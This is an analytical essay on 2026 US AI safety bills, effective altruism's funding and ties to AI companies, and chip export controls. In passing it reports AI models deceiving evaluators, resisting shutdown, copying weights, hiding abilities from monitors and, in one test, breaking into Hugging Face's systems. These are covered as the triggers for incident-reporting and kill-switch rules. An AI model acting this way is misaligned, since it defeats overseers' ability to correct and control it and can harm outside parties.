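Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who is hiring an AI fellow, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would require developers to tell the commerce secretary about certain events within seven days, and some of those events could have come from a discussion on LessWrong. They include a model that tries to deceive its evaluators, resists being shut down or tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make it work) outside the company. If developers have reason to think the consequences could be serious, they would also have to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research, which is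 the first step in the runaway improvement Yudkowsky feared.

The bill even covers near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm. It keeps reports secret and generally bars governments and courts from using them against the company that sent them, to encourage companies to be honest. Officials may still act on a report to prevent a danger, but the bill gives them no specific power to stop a model.

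#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very expensive AI system to keep a working way to cut off its users, stop it running and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. Such incidents include a model hiding its abilities from monitors or interfering with a shutdown, so the secretary could issue an order even if no one had died.

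Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident. During a test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill probably would not have covered this, because it exempts behaviour during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company already sells access to. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once it reaches another company's computers, but a model that existed only inside the laboratory would still be exempt.

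The two July bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as written, a company facing an order from the Department of Homeland Security would have a good argument that the department lacked the power to issue it.

#### The ban on superintelligence

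Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much more drastic bill on 3 September that would ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited recent cases in which models had escaped control at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also quoted promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

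According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying a superintelligent system. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place, and would have the United States seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

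The difficulty is the Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence, which, according to the summary, covers any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is hard to dismiss, because on the day of the announcement OpenAI released Astra, which its president thought might already count as artificial general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, supports a new agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and would bind only one country.

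| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Risk reports, safety plans, audits, incident reports | Commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches |
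| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers the commerce secretary designates | Reports within 7 days | No specific power | $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | A working shutdown method, reports within 15 days | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | $20 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | Permanent ban, and federal approval before release | 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies |

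#### Which come closest to the original concern?

The AI Incident Reporting Act's descriptions of danger are probably the closest to those of the early communities, but its remedy is the mildest. Its seven-day reporting deadline is reasonable if AI improves over months, but the report would arrive too late if a system could go from helpful researcher to uncontrollable in a weekend.

Sanders and Casar's ban is closest in its remedy to what the Singularity Institute wanted, because it alone tries to prevent the dangerous system from existing. But it would also forbid a safe superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to build once they knew how, because they expected great benefits from it. MIRI's treaty proposal is nearer to the older view, since it would halt development until people understand superintelligence better.

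The FRONTIER Act treats loss of control as one of several dangers to manage. Its emergency power covers models inside the laboratory, which the early writers would have considered essential. But the act does not require companies to get permission before release, so it does not quite meet even the minimum Jason Green-Lowe asked for in 2025, which was that some outsider check a billion-dollar model before a company releases it.

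Neither the two bills Moran sponsored nor Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act contains the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". Politicians choose their words to win votes, so their wording is weak evidence of what they fear. The way they promote a bill also doesn't change a company's duty to report a model for resisting shutdown.

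### Did the aims drift?

The history of incident reporting supports the case for starting small. In June 2024 Croxton and colleagues asked for a voluntary hub. That September a House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), went less far, proposing only a study of whether voluntary reporting was needed. Less than two years later Moran's bill proposed compulsory reporting, with fines of up to $2 million a day.

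AI also became much more capable in those two years, so the growing ambition doesn't prove that the earlier requests prepared the way for it. But the printed draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, probably before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so Lieu and Moran seem to have had a bill ready when the news broke. Advocates of preparation say influence should work this way.

The news did not produce a law. In September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to act immediately on what the members called "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). President Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax", and the House was about to leave for a recess that would last through the elections. Unless this Congress passes the bills before it ends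 in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The advocacy groups have made definite requests and spent heavily on elections, so "endless preparation" describes them poorly. ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation both welcomed the AI Kill Switch Act, according to PrimeTel's *Lawmakers propose federal AI kill switch*. ControlAI also wants to ban superintelligence, so a group can apparently support a small measure without giving up a larger goal. The description fits some think tanks and fellowships better, since they exist to supply advice or people and may never have to use their influence for a particular bill.

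The evidence that priorities changed gradually is mixed. MIRI's demands became more radical once it turned to politics. Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety helped to start, was asking for visa restrictions within months of its launch, but that seems to be more because the group was handed to new people than because the original people were corrupted. CSET is a poor test, because most of its staff never held the original aim and so could not have drifted from it.

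Approval-seeking is the hardest to check, because a think-tank researcher who writes about chips to win officials' approval will produce much the same memo as one who writes about them to slow a dangerous race. The difference would show only when the two goals conflicted, for example if officials lost interest in safety but still wanted advice on beating China. An organisation could prepare for that by writing down what it would ask for in an emergency and how much damage to its standing it would accept.

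Small laws can also get in the way of larger ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. ethanelasky fears that a system of licensed assessors could let a company pass over the best evaluator and still claim to have complied fully with the law. The bill lets assessors subcontract parts of their work to specialists, but an official will later write the independence rules that decide who gets a licence. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry has already complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft. The audits could therefore become weaker before anyone can build on them.

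### Extinction and present harms

The essayist complained that a course on AI put discrimination before extinction. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that fear of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. These critics come mainly from AI ethics, a field that studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of technology. Their complaint was the main objection to Horizon's fellows in 2023.

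In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart the two research communities are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of possible safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps from one co-author to the next, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

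They also warned that the links between the fields depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general. Although the communities are separate, half of the researchers in the network had published work that matched both sets of keywords.

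Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two arguments. People in ethics say speculation about extinction diverts talent and money from harms happening now. People in safety say ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to carry out. Roytburg and Miller take neither side and suggest shared tests, such as checking whether a model that resists misuse also treats different groups fairly.

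Some prominent safety advocates reply that extinction matters more. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called superior digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Even if both are right, policymakers may not have to choose between the problems, because a law against biased hiring software makes extinction more likely only if it uses up resources that would have helped prevent it.

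Published research shows little sign that safety grew at the expense of ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, but ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Ethics lost some ground at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, where its share was 4.2% in 2025.

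More surprisingly, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risks or keeping control of an untrustworthy model. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Much work on catastrophic risk appears on forums and company websites instead, so its share of all safety research is probably higher. Still, if conference research has neglected discrimination, a preoccupation with extinction doesn't explain it well.

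Silva's main criticism is that safety research pays too little attention to who is harmed. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which classified most work on social bias as ethics and did not count catastrophic risk alone as a social harm. Silva acknowledges the first problem and also examined the words each paper used, regardless of field. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety issue.

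The safety plans that AI companies publish show the same division. According to Silva, most describe what the company will do if a model can help make a weapon, but not what it will do if a model works worse for Black users. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have such plans, and it defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and lost property. It would not override general laws, state rules on how people use AI, or laws protecting children, so existing protections against discrimination would remain. But a federal licensing system would give companies a strong reason to build tests for catastrophic risks without adding any reason to build tests for discrimination.

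Sanders has tried to join the two concerns. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". A bill can easily include both concerns, but an assessor with a fixed budget and a few weeks before a model's release would have to decide how to divide that time between them.

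## How independent is the field of effective altruism and of the AI companies?

Assessors with only a few weeks have to judge how to divide their time between different kinds of harm, and anyone who dislikes the result will want to know who pays them and who their friends are. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration, critics on the left and some people inside AI safety asked the same questions about the whole field.

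People in AI safety policy can be close to effective altruism, or to an AI company, because they share its beliefs, take its money or know its people. Grant lists show much of the money, and CVs show many of the connections. Outsiders usually have to infer what somebody believes, or whether a group of friends planned something together, and the most serious accusations that autumn relied on such inferences.

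### Dropping the name

Many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, likens the change to a "tidal wave". People who drop the label tend to think that effective altruism led them to the right problem but that they no longer need it, and that a niche ideology would put off the staff and political allies they now need. William MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that he had met the same attitude in AI safety and governance, where some people see effective altruism as "a legacy movement" that will fade away, and don't mind. He would rather effective altruists made the arrival of advanced AI part of their mission.

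Matt Reardon, who used to advise people on careers at 80,000 Hours, thinks the retreat had two causes that predate the collapse of FTX. Effective altruists increasingly agreed that AI mattered most, and they had begun to hire ordinary professionals, of whom they asked "no pledges, no veganism". A nonprofit that needs someone to balance its books doesn't have to take them through moral philosophy first. Reardon calls this a worthwhile experiment, but says that after FTX it became "the only lifeboat in a storm". He now wants people to use the name again, and complains that Anthropic "hems and haws" about its connection to the movement's ideas. (He is starting a project to revive local effective-altruist groups, so he has a use for the name.)

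Leaving effective altruism out of a biography is often honest. The Marine pilot who took an IAPS fellowship has no reason to mention a movement he may never have joined. It would be concealment if somebody who had spent years in effective-altruist organisations told a Senate office that they had nothing to do with them. Most cases lie in between, such as a biography that skips a student group. A congressional aide mainly needs to know who pays for the advice and what the payer wants, and an organisation can state both without discussing its philosophy. Candour is also practical, because old forum posts and conference programmes stay online, where an opponent can find whatever a biography omits and present it as a discovery.

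Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization" (both quoted in Curi and Caputo, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Time magazine had found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a person can work among effective altruists without being one. Dario Amodei apparently goes further than his colleagues, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. Such a denial would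 be hard to defend, since his brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said the change reflected that it now works with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Neither name mentions effective altruism, so the change is weaker evidence of the same retreat than it may seem. A stronger criticism is that it made the money harder to follow. Someone who had read about Open Philanthropy in Politico's 2023 investigation could meet a Coefficient Giving grantee two years later without realizing that the funder was the same.

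### The attacks of September 2026

The Trump administration kept the name "effective altruism" in public debate. In mid-September 2026, after several prominent people in AI had called for slower development, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, the president's former AI czar and still his adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the country against its rivals. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

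The following week, a memo circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei. Elsewhere in the memo, the adviser named both Amodeis as builders of the movement's network and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, found that the hostility was partly cultural. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

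Nolan and Forlini read the campaign as an attempt to discredit a much wider public anxiety about AI before Congress passed laws in response. If so, the campaign had not obviously worked by late September, when they cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show whether the attacks backfired or made no difference. The attacks could still hurt AI legislation in Congress, where a Republican who supports an audit bill now has to explain that it isn't an effective-altruist bill.

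Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about distant poverty inspired the movement, replied in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) pointed out that donors guided by GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This answers the line about shrimp and families well enough, but it doesn't address the administration's practical complaint that a small network has too much say over AI policy.

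Abi Olvera discovered effective altruism while posted to west Africa as a diplomat. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argued that the public judges effective altruists by their loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. She also observed that much of the movement was keeping quiet. When moderate people who work on AI policy stop calling themselves effective altruists, they leave the movement's founders, most alarming members and enemies to define it.

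### Where the money comes from

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety funding, so Coefficient Giving's share can only be estimated. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the foundation had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, or about $100 million a year over roughly two years. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time AI safety staff in 2025, both technical and non-technical. If each cost $191,000, as one of Open Philanthropy's first technology fellows did, total funding would be about $210 million a year, with about half coming from Coefficient Giving.

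The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. McAleese's count of 1,100 people includes civil servants and company employees whom no donor pays, so Coefficient Giving's share of donated money may be well over half. But a technical laboratory that rents a lot of computing power costs more per head than a fellow in a Senate office. The figure may also soon be out of date, because Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that the foundation was considering a $1 billion effort on AI.

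The dependence is plainer at some institutions. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money through 2021, and Coefficient Giving supplies most of the Forecasting Research Institute's. The alternatives are limited, since federal science agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. A group that Coefficient Giving turns down can survive if it finds other rich donors, but the Center for AI Policy could not find enough in 2025. Directors in the field know this, and some presumably avoid annoying the foundation, though nobody could prove it from a grant list.

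In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that effective altruists increasingly spend their money on each other. He has a point about AI safety, where a few like-minded donors pay for the programmes that train researchers and for many of the organisations that hire them. He is less convincing about the movement as a whole. A commenter under Reardon's post noted that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it had set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and that money goes mostly to health in poor countries.

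#### Anthropic's shares

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another of the field's important donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation had made AI risk a priority five years before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain why he took up the cause, but they might make him reluctant to fund some work now. Even if he gives away all his profits from them, a law that hurt Anthropic would leave him with less to give.

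These ties became far more valuable on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. Dario Amodei had written in January that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

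In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher who has turned against the movement, predicted in September that the IPO would bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars" because Anthropic was "basically an EA organization". Stock (2026) called the IPO *Effective Altruism's big payday*. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) wrote that the company's new millionaires and billionaires include open effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight" and some who are merely curious about the movement.

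No one knows how much will reach AI safety policy, because the pledges don't commit donors to a cause and many may prefer to fund work on malaria or animal welfare. But the sums are so large that even a small fraction would transform the field. Shares worth 1% of the company's first-day value would come to $17.5 billion, about 170 times Coefficient Giving's recent annual spending on AI.

Such gifts would free the field from its reliance on Moskovitz, but might make it rely on Anthropic's staff instead. An engineer whose fortune is still in Anthropic shares loses money if Congress passes a strict law, while one who has sold them and bought an index fund loses very little. That second engineer may also know better than anybody what the law should require. Groups that accept this money could reasonably ask donors to sell their shares first.

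### Marriages, old jobs and the autumn's investigations

Some personal ties between the field and the companies are very close. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and sharing a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where Karnofsky went to work in 2025. When Transformer looked into these ties, Christiano worked at CAISI and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

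METR has similar ties. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder. Sources told Transformer that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith. The sources were mostly insiders talking to an outlet with the same main funder, so their assurance carries little weight, but there is no evidence that they were wrong.

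Influence can also spread through such a network without anyone giving instructions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" for a surge of work on interpretability. Young researchers notice what respected people find exciting and what gets funded. To an outsider, this influence would look much the same whether the respected people were right or wrong about the science.

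Conservative investigations that autumn treated ties like these as evidence of a plan. Justin Wang's article in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, is the most detailed. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) starts with the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. A week later, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the incident, the letter and a later resignation to gain influence.

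Wang's evidence about Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, is solid. Hedley has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at its San Francisco conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley's time at Longview. The evidence about Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Wang cites only Adler's previous job at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and his donation to a super PAC that Anthropic's money also reached. The donation doesn't show that Adler had any contact with Anthropic.

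Wang's records show that some of the letter's organisers knew the movement well, but they don't show a secret plan. Advocacy groups ordinarily help employees publish such letters, including within a week of a frightening incident. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranked second among contributors to Representative Ted Lieu and first among contributors to Representative Jay Obernolte, who both introduced AI safety bills that week. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so totals listed under a company's name come from its employees and its political committee. These contributions do connect Anthropic to both men, but their bills would bind the company too.

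Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could end humanity. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who timed his resignation with help from a network skilled at publicity. Yet Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that he quit two months before his shares vested, which meant giving up a lot of money. Coxon could have been sincere even if he had long held these views and had friends who knew journalists.

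Other reports rely heavily on vague words. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that Anthropic's "allies" back groups warning about AI. An ally might be an investor, a former colleague or someone who simply agrees with the company about regulation, and only the investor has money at stake. An email in which a funder told a grantee what to say, or a grant conditional on a policy position, would be much better evidence of control.

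### Whose interests does the network serve?

Critics on the left tend to say that effective altruism serves the technology industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) makes a less personal version of the argument in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. She says that philanthropy can launder a reputation, as when meat producers talk about animal welfare, but that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong. She thinks effective altruism relies on a standard form of economics that treats the economy as free of ethical problems.

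The best evidence for this view is that the movement helped build the industry. It funded OpenAI when the company was small, and many of its members went to work at the leading companies. But institutions with the same funding have also repeatedly opposed those companies. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member, co-wrote a CSET paper that criticised how OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to The New York Times, Sam Altman complained to her that the paper harmed the company. The next month Toner and three other directors dismissed him, though he returned within a week.

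That paper also praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, which fits an accusation popular on the right that the network serves Anthropic against its rivals. A better test of this came in California in 2024, when the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic would not support the bill as written, and asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

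Open Philanthropy had funded the Center, so a group with money from an Anthropic investor had promoted a bill that Anthropic did not want, which a front for the company would hardly have done. But Anthropic got most of the changes it asked for, which suggests that it influenced the bill's author. GovAI and CSET were also at work before Anthropic was founded in 2021, which weakens the accusation. A law that requires every large developer to pay for audits gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI or Google, although it might help all three against smaller firms.

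Connor Williams (2026) makes a different charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic went public. Williams contends that the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should take the lead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which is a party to the dispute because it has distanced itself from effective altruism.

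Williams's point about closeness is harder to dismiss than the other accusations, because it could be true without anyone acting in bad faith. People find it hard to campaign to shut down the company where their friends work. The big funders' refusal to rescue the Center for AI Policy may be an example, though they may have had other reasons, and Tallinn did support the group. On the other hand, several employees of AI companies have endorsed Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because by September the heads of several companies were calling for a slowdown themselves.

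The claim about handing the future to AI concerns belief, so a grant list can't settle it. In the same magazine, Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. The White House memo's author had a similar worry about "possible machine minds". Some philosophers close to effective altruism take the welfare of AI systems seriously. But most of the policy work that the movement's donors pay for is meant to keep people in control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting AI to replace them. Williams's argument about closeness would look much weaker if Coefficient Giving paid for a long campaign against something Anthropic badly wanted, such as freedom to train its next model.

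### Who may judge a model?

Legislators may soon have to decide which of these ties should disqualify someone from the licensed evaluation that the FRONTIER Act would create. Citing private conversations, ethanelasky reported draft conditions that would require evaluators to be for-profit, impose a waiting period on hires from leading AI companies and bar donors linked to those companies.

METR is a nonprofit, so it would fail the first condition, and it might have trouble with the waiting period because many of its staff came from the AI companies. The rule on funders could exclude every organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. ethanelasky thinks the conditions might also exclude Transluce and Goodfire, two groups that study the inner workings of models, though not every condition would apply to each. He works in AI safety in the Bay Area, among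 people who would lose out under such rules.

An evaluator who hopes to return to OpenAI, or whose main donor owns part of Anthropic, has a reason to go easy on one company or hard on another, and the public can't check most of the work. Each condition would address this problem rather badly. The waiting period would cover even former employees who own no shares, and would keep out many of the people who know how these companies train and test models. A narrower rule could let them work as evaluators but bar them from assessing their old employer for a couple of years. A law could also require evaluators to disclose all their donors and limit how much of their budget comes from any one donor.

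Requiring evaluators to be for-profit might even make them less independent. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire and pay their own evaluators, and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies earned their fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to a lot of bad debt. The pitch ethanelasky says he heard was that an evaluator funded by Y Combinator, the start-up investor Sam Altman ran before he ran OpenAI, would be preferable to METR.

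Congress could instead fund evaluations through a levy on every large developer and have an official assign the evaluators, so that neither donors nor the company being evaluated chose them. Without a similar arrangement, a ban on donors' money would leave evaluators dependent on fees from the companies they judge.

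## How much policy can be traced to these institutions?

Those evaluators exist only in a bill, but a good deal of other AI policy has taken effect since 2021. The field's enemies and its fundraisers both credit it with much of that policy, and neither group is a reliable guide. A claim of influence needs a document, testimony or a named participant linking an institution to a particular provision. It also needs a plausible judgement about what the government would have done if the institution had never existed.

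A recommendation that matches a later rule didn't necessarily cause it. Think tanks recommend so many things that some will happen anyway. In its review of 2022, CSET pointed out that the Biden administration had widened visa options for foreign scientists and graduates, and that CSET had recommended such changes in 2019 and 2020. But universities and technology companies had also wanted these changes for years.

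### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls this the most expansive export control action in decades. The restrictions also reach factories abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made anywhere in the world with American technology.

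The evidence for CSET's part is unusually good. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Three CSET researchers, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, had co-written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their grip on chips and chipmaking equipment. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, had included a discussion of the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. By the end of 2021 all three were working for President Biden, along with Matheny and with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI. (Khan went on to be the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI, according to his biography at IFP, a Washington think tank.)

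They had instructions from the presidential transition onwards to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and their plan then grew to cover AI chips. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. One from the Commerce Department said he and his colleagues "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Gregory Allen of CSIS, a think tank that had no part in the work, called CSET and the AI commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question.

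There are named participants and documents, but it is harder to say what would have happened without them. The first Trump administration had put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, used the foreign direct product rule against it in 2020, and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China the best chipmaking machines. McGuire himself said Trump's officials had shown that the legal tools existed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible" over China. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi visited the island in August 2022, and a former official recalled that this made steps already under way "all the more urgent".

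Given all that, some president would probably have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China within a few years, even without this small group. The ban on AI chips owes more to the group, because it makes sense only to someone who thinks computing power will decide who leads in AI, and few officials thought so in 2021. Doug O'Laughlin, who runs a semiconductor consultancy, said one of the biggest surprises in October 2022 was that American companies could no longer sell China AI chips at all.

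It is unclear whether the export controls count as a success for AI safety. Officials defended them as a way to stay ahead of China, and Open Philanthropy had set up CSET partly because it feared a single-minded pursuit of superiority. CSET describes its role modestly, saying that its staff "actively contributed to export control discussions". It also says that in July 2022 they described how earlier unilateral controls on satellites had harmed American competitiveness. They were thus warning about the drawbacks of this kind of policy three months before the announcement, while their former colleagues were writing it.

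RAND had some part in the next round of export controls. In October 2023, as the Commerce Department closed gaps in the rules, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", the Washington Examiner reported. As RAND's chief executive, he had reason to be generous about its influence when speaking to staff, and "informed" doesn't specify how much the analyses affected the rules.

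The policy has been less secure than its design. American makers of chipmaking equipment lobbied with some skill and kept much of their Chinese business. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied badly until 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began dealing directly with President Trump. That August Trump let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. In November 2026 his administration tightened the rules again. It closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies legally obtain up to a quarter of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in early December, still treats it as an open question whether Washington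 will enforce the controls firmly or bargain them away.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to demand the reports. The higher threshold was aimed at future systems, since no known model had passed it.

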